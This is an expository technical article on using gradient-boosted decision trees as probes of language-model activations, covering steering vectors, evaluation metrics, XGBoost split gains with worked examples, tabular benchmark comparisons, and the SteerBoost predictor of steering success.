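# Gradient-boosted decision trees as probes of model internals

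## Activations, probes and features computed from activations

Gradient-boosted decision trees are a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. They are often used on tabular data. Some researchers now train these trees on measurements from inside a language model to predict what the model will do. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, predict whether an attempt to push a model's output towards a chosen concept will succeed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning contains an error. Both projects build on the probe, an older and simpler tool.

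### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually several thousand long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both modules add their output to the vector that came in, and neither overwrites it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a state h goes through a layer in two steps:

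m = h + Attn(h)

new h = m + MLP(m)

The state at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that the modules below have added. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates this only a little.) In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) call this running vector the residual stream, a term they take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the stream has the same width at every layer, a researcher can measure the angle between a state at layer 20 and a vector from layer 10. Such comparisons need some care, since different layers organise information slightly differently.

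An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhao and colleagues study, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each token therefore yields 131,072 numbers, and a 200-token answer yields about 26 million.

### Probes

A probe is a separate classifier or regressor that researchers train on the activations of a model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace the linear version to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. The recipe is short. Run the model over a set of labelled texts, save the activation h at a chosen layer, and fit a weight matrix W and an offset b so that

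ŷ = g(Wh + b)

matches the labels as closely as possible, where g turns the raw output into, say, class probabilities. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear layers in place of W, and gradient-boosted trees can take the same place.

Training a probe changes only the probe's parameters and leaves the probed model's weights and behaviour unchanged. If training also changed the model, a high probe score might reflect something the researchers had put there. Keeping the model frozen also saves compute, because the probe can reuse activations the model already computes when answering a user. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a compute saving of six orders of magnitude over medium-sized language models that do the same monitoring about as well. Kramár and colleagues report that Google uses probes in its Gemini models to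 detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a way to reduce many token positions to a single vector or score. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out portions of the data. They tried six ways to combine positions. The ones that take every token into account (a plain mean and two weighted averages) did best, and using the last token alone did consistently badly. The best method seems to depend on the data, since Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that the maximum over all tokens worked best on machine-written prompts, while the last token worked best on human-written ones.

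### Present content and future behaviour

Researchers use some probes to find out what a representation currently encodes, such as whether a sentence is about France or whether a conversation concerns something dangerous. These labels are properties of the text, so a person can assign them by reading it. Researchers use other probes to predict what the model will do next, such as whether the answer it is about to give will be wrong. To get these labels, someone has to run the model and grade the result.

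Gradient-boosted predictors of steering outcomes and reasoning errors follow earlier work on predicting a model's behaviour. Fan and colleagues list studies that used hidden states from early in a response to predict whether the final answer would be correct, whether the model would hallucinate, and whether the response would be unsafe. The predictor of Zhao and colleagues is a borderline case of forecasting because it uses measurements from the last token of a reasoning step, when the step is already complete. Its labels still describe the model's own performance, as they do in the forecasts.

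Labels of this sort tie a data set to one model. Zhao and colleagues could not use existing data sets of labelled reasoning steps, because those contain only text and the method needs the internal states of the model that wrote it. A probe can also predict behaviour without detecting anything that produces it. On the arithmetic problems in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right final answer to 94.8% of expressions with three operators and 52.8% of those with ten, so a probe that detected only the length of the expression would predict wrong answers better than chance.

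### Steering

Steering intervenes on activations where a probe only measures them. While the model generates text, researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer, and the later layers then work from the altered state:

new state = old state + strength × vector, or h′ = h + αv

The vector v points towards a concept, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, and the steering strength α sets how far to push in that direction. The concept does not appear in the response if α is too small, and the response becomes incoherent if α is too large.

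Both of the usual ways to obtain v start from two piles of text, one that shows the concept and one that does not. Fan and colleagues use 50 examples of each, while Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, use 72 of each. The difference of class means averages the activations in each pile and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

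If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and steering the state (0.5, 2) with strength 1.5 would give (3.5, 2). Another option is to train a linear classifier to tell the piles apart and use its weights as v. The two methods can give different directions, because the difference of means depends only on the averages, while a classifier's weights also depend on how widely the examples scatter around them. Those weights tend to be small for noisy coordinates, even where the averages differ.

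Steering vectors can also differ in length, so the same strength may change the activations slightly with one vector and greatly with another. Wu and colleagues rescale their vectors to length 1, while Fan and colleagues give the length to their predictor as an input. The word "probe" can also cause confusion, because the linear classifier that supplies a steering vector is itself a probe, and Fan and colleagues call that method "Probe". The gradient-boosted probe that later predicts the outcome is a separate model.

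Steering is not an especially strong way to control a model, since Wu and colleagues found that plain prompting beat every steering method they tried. Its appeal is that it needs no retraining and works as an experiment on the model. If pushing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, Barez and colleagues count this as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, which a probe's accuracy does not show.

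### Three kinds of input

Raw activation coordinates are the most direct input to a predictor. An activation vector from Llama 3.1 8B gives 4,096 columns, one per coordinate. These columns keep all the information in the vector, but a single column rarely has a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and a model may also encode a concept as a direction across many coordinates.

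Researchers use learned sparse features to look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Researchers hope that each entry in the list responds to one recognisable thing, such as Polish surnames. A transcoder has the same form but imitates what an MLP does to its input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP and trace the computation through its features. The transcoders of Zhao and colleagues have 131,072 features per layer and keep only the 128 largest values at a time. Most such features make sense to a human reader. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each type without knowing which was which, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

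The gradient-boosted predictors of steering outcomes and reasoning errors take a smaller table of measured quantities, or activation-derived features. Some of these are plain geometry. The norm of a vector is its length, and the norm of the difference between a steered and an unsteered state measures how far steering has moved the state. The cosine of two vectors,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Taken between that same difference and the steering vector, it measures how far the movement followed the intended direction. Other quantities describe graphs. Zhao and colleagues map which transcoder features influenced which others on the way to the model's output (an attribution graph), and then record such statistics as the number of active features, the density of connections and the shortest path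 from an input token to the output.

A cosine with the steering vector has the same definition whether the concept is emojis or physics, but a large value in coordinate 1,207 may be informative for one concept and not for another. This is a good reason to prefer measured quantities, such as this cosine, when a predictor has to handle concepts that are absent from its training set. The drawback is that the researcher decides in advance what information the predictor gets, so the predictor can't use anything the chosen quantities fail to capture.

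### Scoring a predictor

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is misleading when one class is rare. In the data of Fan and colleagues, only 11% to 23% of steering attempts succeed, depending on the model and the type of vector, and the rest are too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with each class weighted equally regardless of its size. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that are correctly predicted.

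Suppose that 70 of 100 steering attempts are too weak, 25 are too strong and 5 succeed. Predictor A never predicts success. Predictor B correctly predicts four of the five successes, but also predicts success for eight attempts that are too weak.

| True outcome | Attempts | A predicts | F1 of A | B predicts | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 70 | 70 too weak | 0.97 | 62 too weak, 8 success | 0.93 |
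| Success | 5 | 5 too weak | 0 | 4 success, 1 too weak | 0.47 |
| Too strong | 25 | 25 too strong | 1 | 25 too strong | 1 |
| Accuracy and macro-F1 | 100 | 95% right | 0.66 | 91% right | 0.80 |

For the success class, B has a precision of 4/12 and a recall of 4/5, which gives an F1 of 0.47. A is more accurate but useless for finding attempts that work, and B has a much higher macro-F1. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores zero on two of the three classes, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.33, which is a convenient floor for comparison.

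Macro-F1 is computed from definite labels, but many predictors output a score that users can cut at any threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate positives from negatives. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives falsely flagged as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In work they describe as preliminary, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to spot prompts about bioweapons and tested them on prompts translated into other languages and encodings. The AUROC was 0.96 with sparse features as input and 0.90 with raw activations, which means the classifiers put about one pair in 25 and one pair in ten, respectively, in the wrong order.

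AUROC does not depend on how common the positives are, so for rare events it can be high even when most of a predictor's flags are wrong. In the arithmetic data of Zhao and colleagues, only 1.2% of reasoning steps are wrong, or 12 in 1,000. If some threshold catches 9 of those 12 and falsely flags 5% of the correct steps, its true positive rate is 75% at a false positive rate of 5%, which is fairly good. But 5% of the 988 correct steps is 49, so only 9 of the 58 flags are right.

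The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) shows this, because it plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Its chance level is the share of positives in the data. Zhao and colleagues ran a dummy classifier, which guesses from the class frequencies alone, on three data sets in which 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% of steps are wrong. It scored an AUPR of 0.0025, 0.012 and 0.065, with an AUROC close to 0.5 each time. An AUPR of 0.12 is therefore ten times chance on the arithmetic steps, of which 1.2% are wrong, though it would be far below the chance level of 0.5 on balanced data. Zhao and colleagues also report a stricter measure, FPR@95, which is the share of correct steps that a predictor falsely flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors. Lower FPR@95 is better. Their tables give all three measures multiplied by 100.

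## How gradient-boosted trees learn, and what kind of input suits them

A decision tree makes a prediction by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. For instance, it might check whether the cosine with the steering vector is below 0.3. The result of each comparison determines which branch the example follows. Each path ends in a leaf, and all examples that reach the same leaf get the same output. A tree therefore divides the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes and gives each box one number.

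One small tree is a crude predictor. Gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman published in 2001, adds up many of them:

score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

When the algorithm adds a tree, it leaves the earlier ones unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. With three outcomes, such as too weak, successful and too strong, the software grows a separate tree for each outcome in every round.

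### The objective and the split gain

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe the boosting software that Fan and colleagues use for their steering predictor. It minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on every tree:

total = Σ loss(yᵢ, scoreᵢ) + Σ Ω(f_k), where Ω(f) = γT + ½λ(w₁² + … + w_T²)

Here T is the number of leaves in a tree, and w₁ to w_T are the leaf outputs, also called leaf weights. The constant γ is a fixed penalty for each leaf, and λ penalises large weights. Both make it harder for a tree to fit noise.

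To choose the next tree f, XGBoost replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current score:

loss(score + f) ≈ loss(score) + g·f + ½h·f²

Here g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss for one example. With the usual logarithmic loss, g = p − y and h = p(1 − p), where y is the true label, 0 or 1, so g is the current signed error. If researchers give some examples more weight, as Fan and colleagues do for rare outcomes, the weight multiplies both g and h.

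All examples in a leaf get the same output w, so the leaf's share of the objective depends only on two sums, G (all the g in the leaf) and H (all the h):

G·w + ½(H + λ)w² + γ

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best leaf weight,

w = −G / (H + λ),

and putting this back gives the leaf's lowest possible value, −½G²/(H + λ) + γ. A split turns one leaf into a left and a right leaf. The reduction in the objective is the split gain:

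gain = ½[G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

A split has a high gain when it separates examples whose errors have opposite signs, because G_L and G_R are then both far from zero. If the errors are mixed on both sides, they cancel within each sum and the gain is small. The total gain from all the splits on a feature is also a common measure of that feature's importance.

There are too many possible trees to compare them all, so the algorithm builds each tree greedily. It starts with a single leaf and sorts the examples by each feature in turn. It then scans every possible threshold, makes the split with the highest gain, and repeats this within the new leaves. Before adding the finished tree to the sum, it multiplies the leaf weights by a learning rate, such as 0.3. This limits the influence of any one tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the fit.

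### A worked split

Take six examples with one feature, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The starting probability is 0.5 for all of them, with λ = 1 and γ = 0. Each example labelled 0 has g = 0.5, each example labelled 1 has g = −0.5, and h is 0.25 throughout. Over all six, G = 1 and H = 1.5. There are five places to split:

| Threshold | G_L | H_L | G_R | H_R | Gain |
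|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.044 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.133 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.514 |
| 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.044 |

The best threshold is 0.45, where the gain is

½[1.5²/1.75 + 0.5²/1.75 − 1²/2.5] = ½[1.286 + 0.143 − 0.4] = 0.514.

The leaf weights are −1.5/1.75 = −0.857 on the left and 0.5/1.75 = 0.286 on the right. With a learning rate of 0.3, the scores move from 0 to −0.257 and 0.086, and the probabilities become about 0.436 and 0.521. Much of the error remains. The same split is still the best in the next round, but its gain has fallen to 0.394 because the errors are smaller.

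The example at 0.8 is on the wrong side of the threshold. A tree with a second level can correct this by splitting the right leaf at 0.75. This split has a gain of 0.362 and produces leaf weights of 0.667 for the middle examples and −0.4 for the last one. The tree then predicts a positive outcome only in the middle of the range, which is useful for steering because steering works only at intermediate strengths. The prediction of a logistic regression on the same feature can only rise or fall along the whole range.

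### Consequences for probing

The scan for a threshold uses only the order of the feature values, not their spacing. If every value in the example were squared, the same five splits would be available with the same gains. Any monotone rescaling of a column therefore leaves the trees unchanged, apart from small differences in where a threshold falls between two training values. This is convenient for a table that mixes cosines with norms that may run into the hundreds. Fan and colleagues normalise each feature before training, but the trees do not need it. However, the rescaling must be the same for every row. Dividing each concept's norms by that concept's own average can change the order of examples from different concepts, which can change the trees.

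Trees also learn interactions between features without needing them specified in advance. A split on a second feature applies only to the examples in one branch of the first, so a tree can treat a large shift in the activations as a good sign when the shift follows the steering vector and as a bad sign when it does not. A linear classifier would need an extra column for the product of the two quantities. The greedy search may miss an interaction if the outcome depends on whether two features are both high or both low and neither is informative alone, because the first split then has no gain on average.

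A useless column does little harm, because it enters a tree only if one of its splits has a higher gain than every split on the other columns. If that never happens, the model is the same as it would be without the column. Some useless columns will be chosen by chance, especially deep in a tree where few examples remain, but the damage tends to be small. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, removed the least important features from a set of ordinary tables and found that boosted trees lost little accuracy even with half of the columns gone. Trees trained on only the removed half did quite badly, so most of those columns carried little information and were not just duplicates of the better ones.

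Boosted trees cannot continue a trend beyond the training data. Every threshold lies between two training values, so all inputs above the highest threshold end up in the same leaf. In the one-split model above, inputs of 0.9 and 900 both get a probability of 0.521. Standard XGBoost has only constants in its leaves. *LinXGBoost* (2017) describes an extension that replaces them with local linear models.

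Gradient-boosted trees predict a constant outside their training range, and how much this matters for a probe depends on the feature. A cosine can't go far outside that range, but norms and steering strengths can. Fan and colleagues found that on two of their three models, steering vectors taken from a linear classifier need strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors do. A predictor trained on the smaller strengths would treat all the larger ones like the largest in its training data. If the strongest steering in that data already makes the model incoherent, stronger steering with the same vector probably will too, and a constant prediction is right. A constant is riskier when an unseen concept has a vector of unusual length, because there is no general reason to expect it to behave like the nearest training concept.

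### Directions and axis-aligned splits

Each split uses one column, so it can only cut parallel to an axis, and a tree needs many splits to follow a slanted boundary closely. Suppose two features x and y are spread evenly over the unit square and the outcome is positive when x + y > 1. A linear classifier can represent this boundary exactly, but a tree has to approximate it with a staircase. With m equal steps, each step covers a strip 1/m wide and misclassifies two triangles with legs of 1/(2m) and a combined area of 1/(4m²). Over all m steps, the tree misclassifies 1/(4m) of the square, which is 2.5% for 10 steps and 1% for 25. The boundary remains a staircase as more trees are added, though its steps become finer.

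The problem grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose an outcome depends on the sum of 4,096 independent coordinates that contribute equally. This is the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation of any one coordinate with the sum is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. In a sample of 1,000 examples, a column with no connection to the outcome typically shows a correlation of about 0.03 by chance alone, so the greedy search would often split on useless columns instead of informative ones. A much larger sample would fix this, but the trees would still need a great many splits. One hundred trees with six levels of comparisons have at most 6,300 splits, or about one and a half per coordinate. A linear classifier combines all the coordinates at once, and its weights can pick up many signals that are too weak to find one by one.

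Named quantities avoid most of this difficulty. For example, computing the cosine between an activation and a steering vector requires a weighted sum over thousands of coordinates. When a researcher supplies the cosine as an input column, that sum is already computed, and a single split can separate activations by how closely they align with the vector. This requires knowing the direction beforehand, which researchers do in steering because they chose the vector. A linear probe on raw activations has to learn its direction from the labels, which takes more data but also works when the direction isn't known in advance.

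Machine-learning researchers describe the same issue in terms of rotation. Rotating a table replaces its columns with mixtures of the old ones while preserving all distances between rows. No information is lost, but a column that used to contain only age now contains a mixture of age and the other columns. A learning method is rotationally invariant if rotating both the training and the test data leaves its predictions unchanged. Ordinary multi-layer perceptrons are rotationally invariant, as is logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on its weights, but trees are not.

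Grinsztajn and colleagues found that trees beat neural networks on the original tables, but the networks beat the trees after a random rotation of the data. The accuracy of a ResNet, a perceptron with skip connections, stayed about the same, while the trees' accuracy fell. The rotation evidently destroyed something in the original columns that had helped the trees.

Rotational invariance also explains why useless columns hurt some neural networks. When Grinsztajn and colleagues added columns of random noise, the perceptron-like networks lost more accuracy than the trees did. They cite Andrew Ng's 2004 proof that the number of examples a rotationally invariant method needs in the worst case grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features. Such a method cannot use the fact that the noise is in separate columns, so it has to learn from the data which directions are noise. *TabPFN*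 (2022) reports the same pattern for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, which held roughly steady as useless columns were added but was highly sensitive to rotation. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies the argument to the search for anomalies in particle collision data, where the original columns have a physical meaning that a rotation would remove.

Raw activations probably resemble the rotated tables, because a single coordinate is often a mixture of several concepts. The experiments on ordinary tables are only indirect evidence about activations, because Grinsztajn and colleagues deliberately excluded data of that kind. They left out tables with more than one column for every ten rows, so a table with 4,096 columns would have needed at least 40,960 rows to qualify. They also left out data in which every column is the same signal measured by a different sensor, which roughly describes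 an activation vector. Only direct tests, such as comparing XGBoost with logistic regression on language-model activations, can show how much performance trees lose on this kind of input.

### Where trees now stand on ordinary tables

Fan and colleagues use boosted trees because they are a strong default for tables with different kinds of features, come with importance scores, and take little compute to train and run. The first reason was much stronger a few years ago. In the 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, trees beat neural networks on tables of about 10,000 rows, no matter how many random settings were tried, up to about 400 per method and dataset.

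Boosted trees had lost this lead three years later, when *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets. The best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees after tuning and ensembling (combining several versions of one model with different settings). On small datasets, the best results came from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. They take the labelled rows of a new table as context and predict the remaining rows without further training.

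Foundation models have since moved well ahead of boosted trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the TabArena rankings as of October 2026, in which foundation models hold the first ten of 99 places. The best boosted-tree entry, a tuned and ensembled LightGBM, is 25th, and the best XGBoost entry is 36th. The ranking uses Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. The top model, Kumo-Tabular, leads LightGBM by 547 points, so its expected odds of beating LightGBM on a given dataset are about 23 to 1.

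Results are closer with older models and no tuning. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the best result from each family of methods on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9%, and the foundation model TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees did best on tables with skewed features, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to splits that depend only on rank. That explanation is plausible in general but doubtful for this experiment, because they had already clipped extreme values and applied a rank-based transformation to most numerical columns for every model, which should have removed much of the trees' advantage.

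Most of these comparisons split rows into training and test sets at random. Predicting steering outcomes is harder for concepts with no training examples. The closest equivalent in tabular benchmarks is a grouped split, which puts all rows from one hospital or customer in either the training set or the test set. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such splits. Tuned trees and neural networks beat the open foundation models on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. In a regression analysis of what held the foundation models back, only these two properties had a significant effect. Several of the researchers had helped build those foundation models, so they had little reason to favour this result. On two example datasets, replacing the grouped split with a random one changed the ranking of methods considerably.

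The steering data have both properties. For each language model, the difference-of-means experiments of Fan and colleagues cover 150 concepts, 50 prompts and 45 strengths, or up to 337,500 rows before exclusions, and the rows are naturally grouped by concept. This makes boosted trees a more defensible choice than their overall rank suggests. But stronger foundation models have appeared since, and in the overall BeyondArena rankings for October 2026, LightGBM is 19th and XGBoost 25th of 41. Those rankings do not list the grouped datasets separately, so it is unclear whether the trees have kept their advantage on them.

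The blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, from July 2026, summarises a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with random splits. It recommends boosted trees for two-class problems with more than about 44,000 rows, but tuned neural networks for large tables with many or unbalanced classes. Steering outcomes have three classes and successes are rare, so by this rule of thumb a neural network might do better than boosted trees.

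Trees still have a clear advantage over linear models on ordinary tables. In the BeyondArena rankings, the tuned and ensembled XGBoost is 205 Elo points above the equivalent linear model, so it should win on about three datasets in four. Jiang and colleagues also found boosted trees much faster than neural networks and suggest running them as a first check before building anything more complex. Speed matters especially for a steering predictor, because its purpose is to save the compute needed to generate full responses, and it may have to score dozens of candidate strengths for a single prompt.

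## Predicting whether steering will succeed

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by generating full responses at many strengths, having a person or another language model grade them, and keeping the strength that works best. The best strength varies with the concept, the prompt and the model, so researchers have to repeat the search whenever one of these changes. A predictor that detected a failing attempt after a few tokens would save most of that work.

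Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt with a random forest, which averages many independently grown decision trees. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London and weddings, always starting from the words "I think". The forest's inputs were the steering strength and summaries of two signals: how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and how far steering had moved the internal state towards the vocabulary that the steering vector promotes. The forest explained 47% or 54% of the variance in a combined score for concept and coherence, depending on which language model graded the responses. However, the signals covered all 30 tokens of each response, so the forest was closer to grading finished text than to predicting in advance whether steering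 would succeed. Nine concepts are also too few to test how well such a predictor works on new ones.

Fan and colleagues use far more concepts and only the first six tokens of a response. They call their data set ASTEER and their predictor SteerBoost.

### The ASTEER data set

ASTEER covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Fan and colleagues steered each model with both common kinds of vector, using the difference of means at 45 strengths and the weights of a linear classifier at 18. They generated one response for each combination of concept, prompt, model, vector type and strength, or 1,417,500 in total. The responses for each model and vector type took about a day and a half to generate on 15 graphics cards.

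There are 50 concepts at each of three levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts are visible on the surface of the text, such as emojis, capital letters or exactly three bullet points. Mid-level concepts mostly concern tone and manner, such as sarcasm or frequent hedging. High-level concepts include personas, such as a lawyer or a motivational coach, and topics, such as physics. Fan and colleagues kept some concepts that look very easy (a formal tone) and some that look nearly impossible (the three bullet points) because they wanted the predictor to learn from both. The prompts are the same for every concept and are a random sample from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They include questions about how to make chocolate chip cookies and what would have happened without the Black Death.

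A language model then grades each response. It labels a response under-steered if the text is coherent but lacks the concept, successful if the concept is present and the text still answers the prompt, and over-steered if the text no longer makes sense as an answer. Empty responses and gibberish count as over-steered. The model's labels agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

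This rubric measures whether the concept is present, not whether steering caused it. For the concept "mentions cooking or recipes", an ordinary answer to the cookie prompt counts as a success even when steering is too weak to change a single word. The label therefore depends partly on how well the prompt fits the concept. The low overall success rate of 11% to 23% also depends on which strengths are in the grid. Adding more extreme strengths would lower it without making any model harder to steer.

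### From a few tokens to a table of features

Fan and colleagues build the inputs for one steering attempt by letting the model generate a few tokens with steering on, then running the same tokens through the model with steering off. They reuse the tokens because the unsteered model might have written something else, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the vector with the effect of different text.

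This gives two versions of the residual stream, which they compare at the first, second, fourth and sixth generated tokens. For each token, they compare the steered layer and the layers 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 after it, which makes 28 positions in total. In the table below, h is the unsteered state at token t and layer offset n, h̃ is the steered state at the same position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

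| Group | Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | SteeringAffinity | cos(h̃, v) | How closely the steered state points along the steering vector |
| Geometry | DeviationNorm | ‖h̃ − h‖ | How far steering has moved the state |
| Geometry | DirectionalSim | cos(h̃, h) | How much of its original direction the state has kept |
| Geometry | DeviationAlignment | cos(h̃ − h, v) | How far the movement follows the steering vector |
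| Dynamics | DeviationRatio | DeviationNorm at t ÷ its value at the first token | Whether the movement grows or shrinks over time |
| Dynamics | DirectionalShift | DirectionalSim at t − its value at the first token | Whether the state keeps more or less of its direction over time |
| Dynamics | AlignmentDrift | DeviationAlignment at t − its value at the first token | Whether the movement turns away from the vector over time |
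| Conditions | VectorNorm | ‖v‖ | The length of the steering vector |
| Conditions | SteeringStrength | α | The multiplier |

In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering with v = (2, 0) and α = 1.5 moved the state from (0.5, 2) to (3.5, 2). The deviation is (3, 0), so DeviationNorm is 3 and DeviationAlignment is 1. Suppose that five layers later the unsteered state is (1, 3) and the steered state is (4, 7). The deviation there is (3, 4), which gives

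DeviationNorm = √(3² + 4²) = 5

DeviationAlignment = (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 2) = 0.6

The later layers have made the disturbance larger and turned it partly away from the intended direction. In a real model, an alignment of 0.6 would still be high, because two unrelated directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. If the deviation at this layer had a length of 10 by the fourth token, DeviationRatio would be 2.

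The first half of the example holds in general. Steering adds αv at one layer, and the earlier layers process the same tokens in both runs, so the two states differ by exactly αv immediately afterward. At that point, DeviationAlignment is always 1 and DeviationNorm equals α‖v‖. The geometry group therefore contains the product of the two steering conditions even when a researcher leaves them out.

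Fan and colleagues add summaries of each quantity to the table: the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum over the whole grid, over the layers at each token, and over the tokens at each layer. A quantity measured at all 28 positions has 4 + 16 + 28 = 48 summaries, which together with the 28 original values make 76 columns. The four geometric quantities alone would fill 304 columns, many of them closely related.

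### Training the predictor

For each row of the table, XGBoost predicts which of the three labels the judge gave to the full response. Fan and colleagues randomly split the concepts into 120 seen and 30 unseen ones, with ten unseen concepts from each level of abstraction. The unseen concepts have no rows in the training data. For the seen concepts, they used 30 of the 50 prompts for training, 15 for validation and 5 for testing, so the seen-concept test uses new pairings of prompts with familiar concepts. The unseen concepts come from the same list as the seen ones and share its style, so they mainly test whether the predictor generalizes to new concepts of a similar kind.

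Without a correction, the trees could reduce their loss by rarely predicting success. Fan and colleagues therefore weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If 50% of attempts were too weak and 15% succeeded, a mistake on a success would count 3.3 times as much as one on a weak attempt. They chose the remaining settings, such as tree size, by macro-F1 on the validation prompts.

### Scores on seen and unseen concepts

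With difference-of-means vectors and all the features, SteerBoost reaches a macro-F1 (multiplied by 100) of 79.6 to 81.0 on seen concepts and 68.8 to 72.4 on unseen ones. Steering success is harder to predict for vectors from a linear classifier, with scores of 68.4 to 74.2 on seen concepts and 65.5 to 68.7 on unseen ones. All of these scores are far above 33, the most a constant prediction could score.

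Fan and colleagues also retrained the trees on each group of features alone. Each cell below gives the score on seen concepts, then the score on unseen ones.

| Vector and model | All features | Geometry | Dynamics | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, Qwen3-1.7B | 79.9 → 70.3 | 75.8 → 72.4 | 70.4 → 68.8 | 69.7 → 56.2 |
| Difference of means, Gemma-2-2B | 81.0 → 68.8 | 75.3 → 71.5 | 69.5 → 70.4 | 68.0 → 52.0 |
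| Difference of means, Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6 → 72.4 | 74.2 → 72.2 | 69.4 → 67.5 | 78.1 → 64.1 |
| Linear classifier, Qwen3-1.7B | 74.2 → 68.7 | 71.5 → 69.5 | 66.2 → 65.6 | 65.8 → 59.5 |
| Linear classifier, Gemma-2-2B | 70.4 → 65.8 | 68.1 → 66.3 | 64.4 → 62.5 | 58.2 → 50.3 |
| Linear classifier, Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 → 65.5 | 68.0 → 65.1 | 64.7 → 61.3 | 70.9 → 57.6 |

The conditions column is a useful baseline because it uses only the steering strength and the vector's length, which require no generated tokens. On seen concepts with Llama-3.2-3B, these two numbers predict almost as well as the full set for one kind of vector and better for the other. One likely reason is that a vector's length can identify its concept, which helps only if the concept is in the training data. On unseen concepts, the conditions score drops by 6 to 16 points, and the full set scores 8 to 17 points higher than the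 conditions. That margin is better evidence than the headline scores are that the first few tokens contain information about the outcome.

Geometry features alone lose only 2 to 4 points on unseen concepts and beat the full feature set there in four of the six settings. The margins are 0.5 to 2.7 points on a single random split with 30 unseen concepts, so they don't establish that geometry alone is better, but they suggest that the other features add little for new concepts. Fan and colleagues keep the full set as their default and recommend geometry alone when new concepts are the priority.

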